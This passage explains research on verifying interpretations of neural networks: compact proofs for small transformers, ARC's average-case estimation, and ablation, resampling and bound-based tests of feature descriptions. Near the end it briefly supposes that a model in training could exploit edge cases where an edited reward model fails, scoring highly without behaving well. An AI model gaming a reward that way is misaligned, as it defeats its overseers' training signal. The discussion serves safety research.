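Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 of their transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These networks have one attention layer and no MLP, and they average 99.92% accuracy.

The last token attends to all four numbers, but much more strongly to large ones, and the network copies whatever it attends to into the output. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. One direction, which represents the size of the number, almost entirely determines the 64 × 64 table of attention scores (before the step that turns scores into proportions). It is around 620 times as strong as the next direction. Copying works for all but the smallest numbers, roughly 0 to 6, and fewer than one sequence in 6,000 consists only of those.

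The team wrote 102 proof strategies that use different amounts of this knowledge. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | What it goes through | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | all sequences of four numbers | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | pairs of numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without "mean+diff" | pairs of numbers | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

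The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. It works because attention takes a weighted average of the tokens' contributions, so a mixture of several wrong numbers can't distort the answer more than the worst of them would alone. If the network is right on every sequence made up of the largest number, the last number and one other number from the original sequence, it is therefore also right on the original sequence. That leaves on the order of 64³ cases to check, which is why the proof is called cubic.

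This argument uses the architecture and very little of what the network has learned. Going below 64³ requires using more of what it has learned. A sub-cubic proof can't check every combination of largest, last and other number, so it treats all sufficiently small "other" numbers alike and assumes the worst copying behaviour found among them. This would make the guarantee much looser if the network attended strongly to those numbers. But a number five below the largest gets only about 1/480 of the largest number's attention, so assuming the worst case loosens the guarantee only slightly.

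### The mean+diff step

The last two rows of the table differ only in one piece of algebra. Suppose we want a lower bound on a sum *f*(*x*, *y*) + *g*(*y*, *z*), but checking every combination of the three variables would take too much computation. We can instead minimize *f* and *g* separately and add the minima. This gives a valid bound, but the two minima may occur at different values of *y*.

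Let *y* be 1 or 2, and suppose *f* depends only on *y*.

| | *f* | *g* at its lowest | *g* at its highest | average of *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *y* = 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 | 10.5 |
| *y* = 2 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The sum is 10 for either value of *y*, so its true minimum is 10. The separate minima of *f* and *g* are both 0, so the obvious lower bound is 0. The sum could reach that bound only if *y* were 1 for *f* and 2 for *g* at once, which is impossible.

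The mean+diff step moves the average of *g* for each *y* over to *f*. The combined part is then 0 + 10.5 or 10 + 0.5, so its minimum is 10.5. The remainder of *g* varies only between −0.5 and 0.5. Adding the two minima gives 10, the exact minimum, still without considering three variables together.

The step is valid for any *f* and *g*, but it helps only if *g* depends mostly on *y* and hardly at all on *z*. Gross and colleagues had found by studying the networks that some components barely vary with one of their variables. Applying the step raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% with the same order of computation.

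### Small errors that add up

A proof can give a vacuous guarantee even when every approximation in it is good. The table of attention scores is the product of several matrices, and replacing the finished table by its one strong direction causes only a small error. To avoid computing this product, Gross and colleagues also tried simplifying each matrix separately. Each error was again small, but they had to assume in the proof that the errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the accuracy guarantee was trivial.

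If 10,000 errors of size 0.01 all have the same sign, they add up to 100, but if their signs are random, the total is typically around 1. To prove the smaller figure, we have to show why the errors don't line up, not just that it would be a strange coincidence if they did.

Gross and colleagues call these "compounding structureless errors", and they suspect that often no short explanation exists for why the errors cancel. If so, the only way to show that they cancel would be to do the full multiplication, which the proof was meant to avoid. Their networks have only one layer. In deeper networks, each layer can amplify the previous layer's errors, which is partly why the crosscoder proof in *Interactions between crosscoder features* gives no useful bound for a whole model.

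### A case where everything interacts

The networks above have no MLP, so they avoid the nonlinear step that causes most interactions between features. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) analyses an MLP directly. Its networks add two numbers *a* and *b* modulo 59, so the sum starts again from 0 after 58. Earlier researchers had found that such networks represent each number by the sines and cosines of a few multiples of it, but they had treated the MLP as a black box and checked its behaviour by running all the inputs.

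The answer depends on quantities such as cos(*k*(*a* + *b*)), where *k* is one of the network's frequencies. This equals cos *ka* cos *kb* − sin *ka* sin *kb*, so each term is a product of a function of *a* and a function of *b*. No sum of separate effects of *a* and *b* can produce it. Features of the two numbers interact on almost every input, so an analysis that relies on weak interactions cannot work here.

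A short description exists all the same, because the interaction follows a formula. Yip and colleagues found that nearly every neuron responds to a single frequency and has its own phase *φ*, a shift of the wave it responds to. The neuron's effect on the output has a phase of almost exactly 2*φ*. Up to a scale factor, the neuron's contribution to the score of a candidate answer *c* is the height of the curve inside this integral at the point *φ*:

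$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\big[\cos\!\big(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\big)\big]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

The right-hand side is largest when *c* is the correct sum. The phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons approximates the integral the way thin rectangles approximate the area under a curve.

We can bound the error of this approximation without running any inputs. The linear half of the ReLU is easy to handle separately, and the slope of the remaining curve is never steeper than 2, so a rectangle of width *w* centred on its neuron's phase is off by at most *w*²/2. The widths come from the weights and don't depend on *a*, *b* or *c*, so adding up these error bounds once covers every input. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of parameters, rather than to parameters times inputs.

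For the four frequencies of the team's main network, the bound on the relative error was between 0.48 and 0.70. When they ran all the inputs, the actual error was between 0.03 and 0.05. Any bound below 1 counts as non-vacuous here, but a better comparison is the bound of 0.85 from a naive calculation. They repeated the analysis on 151 networks, and in 100 of these the input and output frequencies matched for every neuron. The median bound for those 100 networks was 0.40, counting only the network–frequency pairs for which the integral was a good approximation.

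The bound is loose because it adds up errors that partly cancel between neighbouring regions. These errors arise because the rectangles overlap in some places and leave gaps in others. Yip and colleagues could not find a computationally efficient way to account for the cancellation.

### Two explanations of the same networks

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues used compact proofs to judge between rival explanations of networks that combine rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 such rearrangements, together called *S*₅. Given two rearrangements, the network has to name the single one that has the same effect as doing the first and then the second, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

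Two groups of researchers had already explained such networks, in ways that seemed to conflict. One group proposed that the network represents rearrangements as matrices and multiplies them, but did not explain how the ReLU neurons carry out the multiplication. The other proposed coset concentration, in which each neuron responds identically to all members of certain blocks of rearrangements. If so, a verifier should be able to check just one member of each block. But coset concentration leaves the strength of a neuron's response to each block mostly unspecified, and the verifier has to assume the worst case for everything unspecified. The resulting lower bound on accuracy was 0% for all 100 networks tested.

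The new explanation describes how the neurons fit together. Each group of neurons is built around a small set of points that rearrangements shuffle among themselves, such as five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. An idealised network with this structure behaves in essentially the same way on all 14,400 inputs, so one run checks it on all of them. The verifier builds the idealised network, finds the right answer's lead over the next-highest score, and bounds how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones. It counts the real network as correct on every input where the lead is larger than this bound.

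This took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. The roughly threefold speedup is modest, but it increases for larger groups because the computation grows with the square of the group's size, rather than with the cube as in brute force. The verifier guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks.

For most of the others it guaranteed nothing. When the team looked inside those networks, they found that many did not match the explanation. In some, a vector that should have been the same across a group of neurons varied, and others lacked some of the required neurons. Among the 55 networks with neither defect, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

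### Estimates instead of guarantees

Worst-case reasoning has trouble with errors that cancel, so one alternative is to give up guarantees and estimate what happens on average. The simplest version is to record how often each feature takes each strength, then calculate the average effect of the nonlinear steps as if the features varied independently.

Features can be independent in this sense and still interact. Suppose two features each contribute +1 or −1 to a ReLU neuron, with equal probability. Each alone would produce an average output of 0.5, so without interaction the two together would produce 1. If they vary independently, the neuron's input is 2 a quarter of the time, 0 half the time and −2 a quarter of the time, so its average output is only 0.5. The estimate includes this interaction and gives the correct average without requiring anyone to look at individual inputs.

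The estimate is wrong if the features are related. If they always have the same sign, the average output is 1, and if they always have opposite signs, it is 0. Without information about how the features occur together, the true value could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

In exchange, the computation grows in proportion to *n* instead of *n*². If each feature's strengths are sorted into *m* bins, the calculation takes about as much work as *nm*² runs. With 100 bins and 34 million features, this is around 3,400 times less than checking all pairs. With the same number of bins and 1,536 features, it is more than checking all pairs, so the method saves work only for large dictionaries.

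The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, has taken average-case estimation furthest, though without using dictionary features. ARC's *Competing with sampling* aims to estimate a network's average output from its structure at least as accurately as running random inputs for the same amount of time would. The post gives an example in which an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three separate probabilities takes about three million samples, whereas seeing the combination once would take around 10¹⁸. The analysis has to be right about independence, because if the three conditions always occurred together, the probability would be one in a million, a trillion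 times higher.

ARC also describes how such an estimator should treat individual runs. Suppose the only available explanation of a network predicts an average output of 0, but a hundred test inputs all give 1. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1. ARC's estimator would return 100/2ⁿ, where 2ⁿ is the number of possible inputs, because it counts the hundred observed results but has no structural reason to extend them to other inputs. This avoids treating an unrepresentative sample as representative, but the estimate can be badly wrong without a good explanation.

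So far the method works for random networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) starts from the distribution of the inputs and approximates the distribution of the activations layer by layer. It tracks averages, variances, covariances and some higher-order cumulants, which describe how the distribution departs from a bell curve. When the target error is small enough, its best algorithm reaches that error faster than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width.

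In tests on networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These figures count arithmetic operations. The unoptimised code often takes longer to run than sampling, according to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*.

Random samples usually miss rare events, but the new algorithm estimated probabilities of about two in a million with a relative error below 30%, using as much compute as 5,695 samples.

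Trained networks are harder to analyse than random ones. With random weights, the activations stay close to a bell curve, so a few low-order statistics capture most of what matters. Training can make particular higher-order statistics important, but there are far too many to track them all. ARC hopes to give the algorithm an explanation that identifies the important ones, and to build this explanation step by step during training. *Competing with sampling* conjectures that finding the explanation should take no longer than training the network, up to a constant factor.

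People disagree about whether this is realistic. One view in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* is that explaining anything interesting depends on an extremely hard problem that nobody knows how to solve. Someone later replied that the plan had become more concrete and no longer seemed to need a solution to that problem. Meanwhile, ARC has launched a public contest to improve the algorithms for random networks.

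### Does a shorter, tighter proof mean better understanding?

The argument for using compact proofs to measure understanding is that someone who knows a network's mechanism should be able to skip work without losing accuracy. Gross and colleagues tested this by counting each proof's "unexplained dimensions", the values that someone would still have to fill in by observation if the proof's assumptions about the network were correct. Shorter proofs left fewer unexplained dimensions, with about 2³⁰ for brute force, 2¹⁴ for the cubic proof, and 2¹² or 2¹³ for the sub-cubic proofs.

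This agreement follows partly from how the count is defined. The 2³⁰ for brute force is the number of entries in a complete table of results (64⁴ sequences times 64 scores), so a proof with fewer cases will almost automatically have a smaller count.

A better test keeps the proof length fixed. Some of the sub-cubic proofs assume that a single direction determines the attention scores, which is closer to true for some of the 151 networks than for others. The networks that fit this assumption better got tighter bounds. In the type of proof where the trend was clearest, the fit accounted for about 41% of the variation in the bound. So the tightness of a bound partly reflects how faithful the description is.

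The tightness of a guarantee also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. The mean+diff step doubled a guarantee, but the team learned nothing new about the networks from it. The description behind the modular-addition bound is accurate to within 5%, but the bound is about ten times larger than the real error because of cancellations that the proof can't use.

A vacuous bound is therefore weak evidence against an explanation. The bound from coset concentration was 0% for every network, yet Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found that all of their networks do have the property it describes. They acknowledge that their verifier may have been more pessimistic than necessary, since there is no fixed procedure for turning an informal explanation into a proof. A tight bound from a short proof is much stronger evidence for an explanation, because it's hard to see how a mostly wrong description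 could produce one. Ordinary ablation experiments had the opposite weakness in this case, giving results in the direction that coset concentration predicts even on a network where the explanation could not be true.

A good bound can also leave out part of the mechanism. The integral that Yip and colleagues used predicts that the network's scores should shrink for certain differences between *a* and *b*. A simpler formula without this shrinkage accounted for 98% of the variation in the full scores, compared with 86% for the integral. The team attributed this to a second, weaker frequency in most neurons, which raises the scores where the main one is weak. Their bound was correct but covered only the main frequency, and they discovered the gap by comparing the predictions with the network's actual outputs.

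Running time is only one measure of an explanation's simplicity. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish the number of things an explanation refers to, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it, and note that different measures can rank the same explanations differently. They consider compact proofs promising because the method takes several virtues of a good explanation into account at once (Jaburi also worked on the *S*₅ proofs), but they say the field still needs a clear definition of simplicity.

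None of these measures requires that people understand the explanation. ARC expects that a full explanation of a trained network could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to humans, and accepts this because the explanation is meant for use by an algorithm. Per-feature analysis has the stricter requirement that people can both read and check its descriptions, and a verifier's running time doesn't measure how readable they are.

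## When a feature-level description is representative

A per-feature description is representative if the effect it assigns to each feature alone is close to the effect that feature has on inputs where it is active alongside other features.

Suppose someone assigns feature *i* the effect *e*ᵢ(*s*) at activation strength *s*. On an input *x*, the feature has strength *f*ᵢ(*x*). Its actual effect Δᵢ(*x*) is the output with everything present minus the output with only this feature missing. The description is representative for feature *i* if

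$$\big|\Delta_i(x) - e_i(f_i(x))\big| \le \varepsilon$$

on all but a share δ of the inputs where the feature is active. A claim of this kind has to specify the output, the inputs it covers, the tolerance ε and the share of exceptions δ. A worst-case guarantee sets δ to zero.

In the restaurant example, the praise feature adds 3 to the score by itself. But in "The bread was not good", removing the feature would raise the score from −2 to −0.3, so its effect there is −1.7. Describing the feature as adding 3 is therefore representative for reviews without negation but very inaccurate for reviews with it.

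The tolerance ε has to be small because errors can add up. With 20 active features, the total can be off by 20ε, or by more if a feature's error exceeds ε when some of the 20 are missing.

A description can fail in three ways. First, the dictionary may leave something out, which causes reconstruction error. Without a feature for sarcasm, the total will be wrong for "Great, cold soup again", however accurate the other features' effects are. A better dictionary would help. Second, the dictionary may contain every relevant feature, but one feature may change another's effect, as negation does with praise. This interaction needs a rule for the pair. Third, the effects may be right on every tested input, but the claim may extend to inputs that the test left out. Fixing this coverage problem requires testing more inputs or narrowing the claim.

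### Reconstruction error and loss recovered

The weakest check measures how far the reconstructed activations are from the real ones, usually as the fraction of variance unexplained. This is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for a dictionary that does no better than always guessing the average activation. A low value shows that the dictionary captures most of the variance, but it may still miss something important, because a component with 1% of the variance can determine the model's answer. The check also doesn't test the effects assigned to features, so a claim like "praise always adds 3" would pass even if it were wrong.

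Loss recovered takes the rest of the network into account. One runs the network on the same text three times: unchanged, with the reconstruction in place of the real activations, and with zeros in their place. If the losses (average prediction errors) are *L*, *L*_rec and *L*₀, then

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{rec}} - L}{L_0 - L}.$$

The fidelity score in *Interactions between crosscoder features* is the fraction of the loss increase from zeroing a layer that is avoided by using the reconstruction instead. If the loss is 3.0 with the original layer, 3.2 with the reconstruction and 7.0 with zeros, the score is 95%. If zeros raised the loss only to 3.4, the same reconstruction would score 50%, so a high score may just mean that the network does very badly without that layer.

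A high score shows that the features together carry most of what the later layers use on average text. It doesn't test a description of what the features do in combination, because the network still computes that. The network correctly gives −2 for "not good", so the test again misses the error in "praise always adds 3". Averaging also hides rare failures. If the reconstruction raises the loss by 5 on one token in 10,000, the average loss rises by only 0.0005.

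### What sparse autoencoders leave out

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) studied the reconstruction error of SAEs. "Dark matter" is their term for the variance that an SAE fails to explain. They used published SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

If the error consisted only of features that the dictionary had not learned, it should be largely predictable from the activation. Each missing feature would be a direction in the activations, so a linear map could estimate its strength and rebuild its contribution. Engels and colleagues fitted the best linear map from the activation to the error vector on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. They call the part it predicts linear error and the remainder nonlinear error. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the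 SAE. The size of the error was easier to predict than its direction, with 70% to 95% of the variance in size explained.

The split matters most for what happens as dictionaries grow. The table gives percentages of activation variance, calculated from the team's fitted curves for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 features active per token.

| Features in the dictionary | Unexplained | Linear error | Nonlinear error |
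|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 31% | 19% | 12% |
| 131,072 | 25% | 13% | 12% |
| 1,048,576 | 22% | 10% | 12% |
| No limit (extrapolated) | 19% | 6% | 12% |

The linear error shrinks as the dictionary learns more features, while the nonlinear error stays roughly constant, especially in the middle layers. In some other layers, the nonlinear error falls slightly as the dictionary gets wider.

Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the SAE trained on the other part, and its features were slightly harder to interpret. These differences are modest, but they fit the idea that nonlinear error contains fewer undiscovered features. It might include nonlinear functions of features, which no SAE of any size could learn. Both parts raised the network's loss roughly in proportion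 to their size, so nonlinear error isn't harmless noise.

A better method of choosing which features to activate reduced the total error slightly but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Allowing more active features per token reduces the nonlinear part and also makes the description of every token longer.

One common technique keeps this gap out of the results. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studied features in Gemma 2 2B by inserting an SAE after every layer and adding the part of the activation it missed back as a fixed correction. The network then gives exactly its original outputs until a feature is removed, so loss recovered is 100% by construction. But on the paper's prompts, the SAEs left between 6% (first layer) and 53% (layer 22) of the variance unexplained. At layer 22, the experiment could therefore only remove features that accounted for about half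 of the variance, while the other half stayed fixed.

### Removing features one at a time

Ablating a single feature measures Δᵢ(*x*) directly. If the result matches the assigned effect on every input in a sample, the description is representative for that sample. People usually report an average, which can match even when the description is wrong.

Suppose a feature adds 1 on 99% of the inputs where it is active and subtracts 5 on the other 1%. Its average effect is 0.94, so judged by the average it looks like a harmless feature that adds about 1. A random sample of 100 inputs where the feature is active has a 37% chance of including none where it subtracts 5.

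Reporting the spread is of limited help. The standard deviation here is 0.6, or about 0.63 times the average. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured the exact effects of connections between components in GPT-2-small on individual inputs, and often found a standard deviation of about half the average, so this example would hardly stand out among ordinary connections. The smallest effect, or the effect at the 1st percentile, is more likely to show the reversal.

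Single ablation can also make an important component look irrelevant, because another may take over when it is removed. The standard example is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In GPT-2-small, three attention heads (units that each move information between tokens) are largely responsible for writing the name. The model normally gives the right name a lead of 2.57 over the wrong one. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three heads changes this lead by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. The damage from removing the three heads and the backups together is 1.9 times the sum of the damage from removing each alone.

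Gong and colleagues prove that more careful measurement can't always solve this problem. They construct a model in which a backup component and an irrelevant one have the same activations, the same gradients and the same effect when removed alone. Any score based on those quantities gives both components the same value, although the backup becomes important once the main component fails.

### Removing features together

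Detecting a backup requires removing two things at once, as in the two-by-two difference. If this difference is close to zero for every pair on every input in a sample, there are no pairwise interactions against the backgrounds those inputs provide.

Some false descriptions still pass both checks. Suppose the output is 1 if at least one of three features is present, and all three are. Removing any one or two of them leaves the output at 1, so every individual effect and every pairwise interaction is zero. The description "none of these features matters" therefore passes both checks, even though removing all three changes the output to 0.

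In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) made circuits small enough to test every pair of connections. The method alternates between cutting weak connections and lightly retraining the model to reproduce its original outputs through the remaining ones. In 48 runs, with 169,476 ablations, every circuit contained at least one interacting pair, and the median number of interacting partners per connection was 7.4. Testing one connection at a time would have missed many of these interactions. On a Python documentation completion task, removing the whole circuit reduced median accuracy from 100% to zero, but removing any single connection from the largest of these circuits lowered accuracy by less than 5 points.

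These circuits are made of connections between attention heads and MLPs rather than learned features. Cutting a circuit down until it only just works may itself make its parts more dependent on each other. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the parts of a small circuit are independent.

Senthil Kumar tested every subset of connections in 19 of the smallest circuits. Eight of these circuits contained connections they didn't need. In the worst case, the method had kept 12 connections when 3 were enough. Such tests are possible with 13 connections, which have 8,192 subsets, but not with 400.

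Gong and colleagues avoid testing every subset by first removing a known set of components, then measuring how much each remaining component's effect has grown. This growth includes interactions of every order between that component and the removed set, and the number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of candidates. When heads were scored by this growth, a randomly chosen backup head scored higher than a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. The method requires knowing the right set to remove. When the team removed other groups of three heads that did similar damage, the backup heads ranked lower than chance would predict.

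### Resampling the context

Removing features tests them in fewer combinations than occur in real text. A stricter approach keeps what is important according to the description and varies everything else. Redwood Research developed this approach, called causal scrubbing, in 2022.

Suppose someone claims that a review's score depends only on whether praise and negation are present. One can test this by swapping feature activations between reviews. For a review with praise and no negation, one can take the praise feature's activation from another review with praise, and the food feature's activation from any review. If the claim is right, making many such swaps at once, over many reviews, shouldn't make the network perform worse.

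Passing the test shows that the details the claim treats as irrelevant can vary as they do in the data without hurting average performance. The test examines each feature alongside many more combinations of other features than single ablation does. But a claim that includes irrelevant details will also pass. If someone adds that the score depends on the day of the week, the test keeps the day fixed, so the addition can't make the claim fail even if the day has no effect. Rare combinations of features can also be missing from the swaps, or affect the average too little to be noticed.

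This standard has proved hard to meet. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a 2025 paper about networks trained to have few nonzero weights, instead uses mean ablation, which sets everything outside the circuit to its average value. In the paper's early results, one of causal scrubbing's two conditions was by itself much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. The paper argues that the resulting loss of faithfulness is not so bad, but acknowledges that mean ablation can put the network in unnatural states and remove variation it depends on.

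### Worst-case bounds

A worst-case bound is an upper limit on the error for every input in a stated set. A description that passes this test has no exceptions within that set, not even rare ones or ones that an attacker might look for.

The set of inputs a result covers may be small. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares three ways of testing a circuit: setting everything outside it to zero, setting everything outside it to averages from 100 training samples, and proving that no values the outside parts could take would change the output by more than a tolerance. The proof covers only the values that can arise when the input varies within a small range around a given example, so a proof for one photograph doesn't extend to a different photograph. This test is less severe than a pessimal ablation, which uses the most harmful values whether or not any input produces them.

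Proving a bound also doesn't show that a feature has been labelled correctly. Suppose we prove that a certain direction always adds between 2.9 and 3.1 to a review's score. The bound would still hold if the direction had been wrongly labelled "praise" and was really active on exclamation marks.

### Whether the scores depend on the method

Most ablation checks require choosing what replaces the missing part. If a score changes greatly with this choice, it is hard to treat the score as a property of the description. Most research on how the replacement affects the score concerns circuits of heads, MLPs or neurons.

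Circuits are commonly scored on faithfulness. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines this as the circuit's performance when everything else is set to its average, rescaled so that the full network scores 1 and the fully ablated network scores 0. A second score, completeness, measures the performance that remains after ablating the circuit itself. It should be near 0, and a higher value suggests that backup components outside the circuit have taken over.

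*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) re-examined the IOI circuit, which had originally scored 87% for faithfulness. Scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%, depending on whether the ablations were applied to components or the connections between them, whether they replaced activations with averages or with activations from another prompt, and whether they treated token positions separately or together.

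The score even depends on whether you average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model gives the right name a lead of 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit gives it a lead of 2 on both. Dividing the average leads gives 2/2.5 = 80%, while averaging the two percentages, 50% and 200%, gives 125%. Miller and colleagues found the same kind of gap in the real data. They also found that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts, with the middle half of the scores spanning up to 50 percentage points.

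Some of this disagreement is about what counts as part of the task. In one tiny network with a known program, a connection carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. The connection seems unnecessary if you swap in its value from another input, since this changes nothing, but it seems essential if you set it to zero, since this destroys the position information. Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts isn't enough to identify the best circuit unless the ablation is also specified.

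More recent results are mixed. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with mean ablation instead of zero ablation and reached the same conclusions. Across pairs of tasks, the accuracy lost under the two kinds of ablation correlated at 0.97 for circuits of heads and MLPs, and at 0.80 to 0.86 for circuits of neurons. But these experiments remove a circuit and measure the lost accuracy, whereas the unstable IOI scores come from keeping the circuit and ablating everything else.

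The choice of components is less stable than the damage. Li and Subramani compared two methods of estimating which components matter, and the circuits the two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23 (1 means identical and 0 means nothing in common). That is lower than the 0.56 overlap between circuits that a single method found for *different* tasks. Méloux and colleagues resampled the data and got an average overlap of 0.56 between the resulting circuits. In one model, changing the type of ablation and the averaging rule replaced a circuit of 28 connections with one of 10, and the two shared only three connections. Yet they disagreed with the full model on 19% and 20% of inputs. A good score therefore doesn't show that a circuit is the only reasonable description.

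*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) measures how the effect of the same set of heads changes under removal and two kinds of replacement. It reports the dependence on method as a result instead of assuming that one ablation is correct.

Sparse features have a more natural "off" state than heads do. If a feature has strength 5 on 1% of tokens and is otherwise inactive, its average is 0.05, so it makes little difference whether you replace its strength with zero or with the overall average. This advantage disappears if the average comes from a narrow set of prompts. A feature for personal names is active in every IOI prompt, so replacing its strength with the average over those prompts hardly removes it.

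Li and Subramani's experiment with SAE features also shows how an average over inputs can be unrepresentative. For the IOI task, they identified 256 features that were among the most important on at least half the prompts. Removing all 256 left accuracy at 100%. Removing each prompt's own most important features made the correct name at least 160,000 times less likely. The shared features apparently represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt.

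### What a sample can miss

If a description fails on a fraction *p* of inputs, the probability that *n* independent test inputs all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about *e*^(−*pn*). This falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3, so *n* tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For 10,000 tests, the limit is 0.03%, which still allows 300,000 failures in a billion tokens.

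The rule assumes independent samples, so 10,000 tokens from a few documents are much less informative than 10,000 tokens each from a different document. It also applies only to the distribution the samples came from. A test on restaurant reviews gives no limit for legal contracts, or for text written to cause a failure.

Rare pairs of features are a particular problem. A pair that occurs once in a million tokens has only a 1% chance of appearing in a 10,000-token test. A test would need about three million tokens to have a 95% chance of including it. Such pairs matter because there can be many of them. If a dictionary has 100,000 pairs that each occur once in a million tokens, one of them turns up every ten tokens on average.

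Another option is to add both features to an activation artificially and measure their interaction. This avoids waiting for text that activates both, but it doesn't show whether any real text would.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked at the worst inputs directly. They measured how far a circuit's predictions were from the full model's on a million combinations of a prompt and a replacement prompt. For the IOI circuit, the average divergence was 5.15 and the largest was 14.64. For a circuit that completes a range of years with a later year, the figures were 2.09 and 5.31, and even in the ten worst cases its top prediction agreed with the model's.

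The IOI circuit's worst failures often occurred on prompts that mentioned a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that romantic contexts activate parts of the model outside the circuit. Their prompts used only eight different objects, so even testing a million combinations leaves almost every possible object untested.

They also calculated how many independent samples it takes to set an upper limit on the error for most inputs. With 1,049 samples, one can be 95% confident that the limit holds for 99% of inputs. Being 99.9% confident that it holds for 99.9% of inputs takes 31,236. Collecting this many samples is feasible, but even the stricter limit doesn't cover the remaining 0.1% of inputs.

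### How much fidelity is enough

For many purposes, a description that is right on average is good enough. Someone who wants to find a feature to study, or learn why a model often makes a certain mistake, can tolerate exceptions and check the conclusion by experiment. Miller and colleagues treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any interpretation leaves something out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count usefulness on a practical task as one sign of a good explanation, alongside success on data unseen when the explanation was made. Requiring worst-case bounds would rule out nearly every current description of a large model, including some that help people make correct predictions.

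uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso argue for a stricter standard if people want to use circuits for guarantees or in safety-critical systems. Their reason is that attackers and optimisation processes find edge cases. Suppose researchers edit a reward model, which scores another model's behaviour during training, so that it fits human values better. The model in training may find the unusual situations where the edit fails, because those are where it can get a high score without behaving well. They concede that this remains speculative until people build safety measures on circuits.

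The two positions are compatible because they apply to different uses. A failure rate of one in a million is a good estimate of future failures if future inputs come from the same distribution as the test inputs. If something selects inputs *because* they cause failures, the rate is not a valid estimate, and only a bound or a deliberate search for failures is relevant.

A compromise would be to rely on a description only for combinations of features that someone has tested, and flag all others. With the 100,000 rare pairs described above, a system tested on 10,000 tokens would still raise a flag about once every ten tokens.

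## Bounding a crosscoder's error one feature at a time

A worst-case bound covers untested combinations of features, but it saves work only if deriving it doesn't require running every input. *Interactions between crosscoder features* sketches a way to derive such a bound from a crosscoder by following the crosscoder's error through the network layer by layer. At each layer, the derivation separates the features' individual effects from the effects they have only in combination, which give the interaction metric.

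### Splitting the loss

The derivation uses a simplified network that handles one token and does not convert words to vectors or vectors to words. An input passes through *N* layers to produce a vector *a*ᴺ, and the loss is the distance between *a*ᴺ and the correct vector *y*.

The crosscoder describes the input by a list of activation strengths, *f*ᵥ for feature *v*. If *d*ᵥˡ is the feature's direction at layer *l*, the decoded activation there is

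$$\hat{a}^{l} = \sum_v f_v\, d_v^{\,l}.$$

By the triangle inequality, going straight from one point to another is never longer than going through a third. Taking the crosscoder's final vector as the third point gives

$$\|a^N - y\| \;\le\; \|a^N - \hat{a}^N\| + \|\hat{a}^N - y\|.$$

The last term is the error of the crosscoder's own prediction. It depends only on the stored strengths and the directions, so a verifier can calculate it for every input without running the network. If the crosscoder's prediction is 0.3 from the correct vector and the network's output is within 0.2 of that prediction, the network's loss is at most 0.5.

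The 0.2 is the hard part because it involves the network's real output. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, split the loss in a similar way for sparse autoencoders, but they measure the gap by running the model on held-out text with the autoencoder's reconstruction substituted at one layer, as in a loss-recovered test. Their upper bound on the original model's average loss is the sum of the loss with the reconstruction, the average change in loss, and allowances for sampling error and for features missing from an earlier calibration text.

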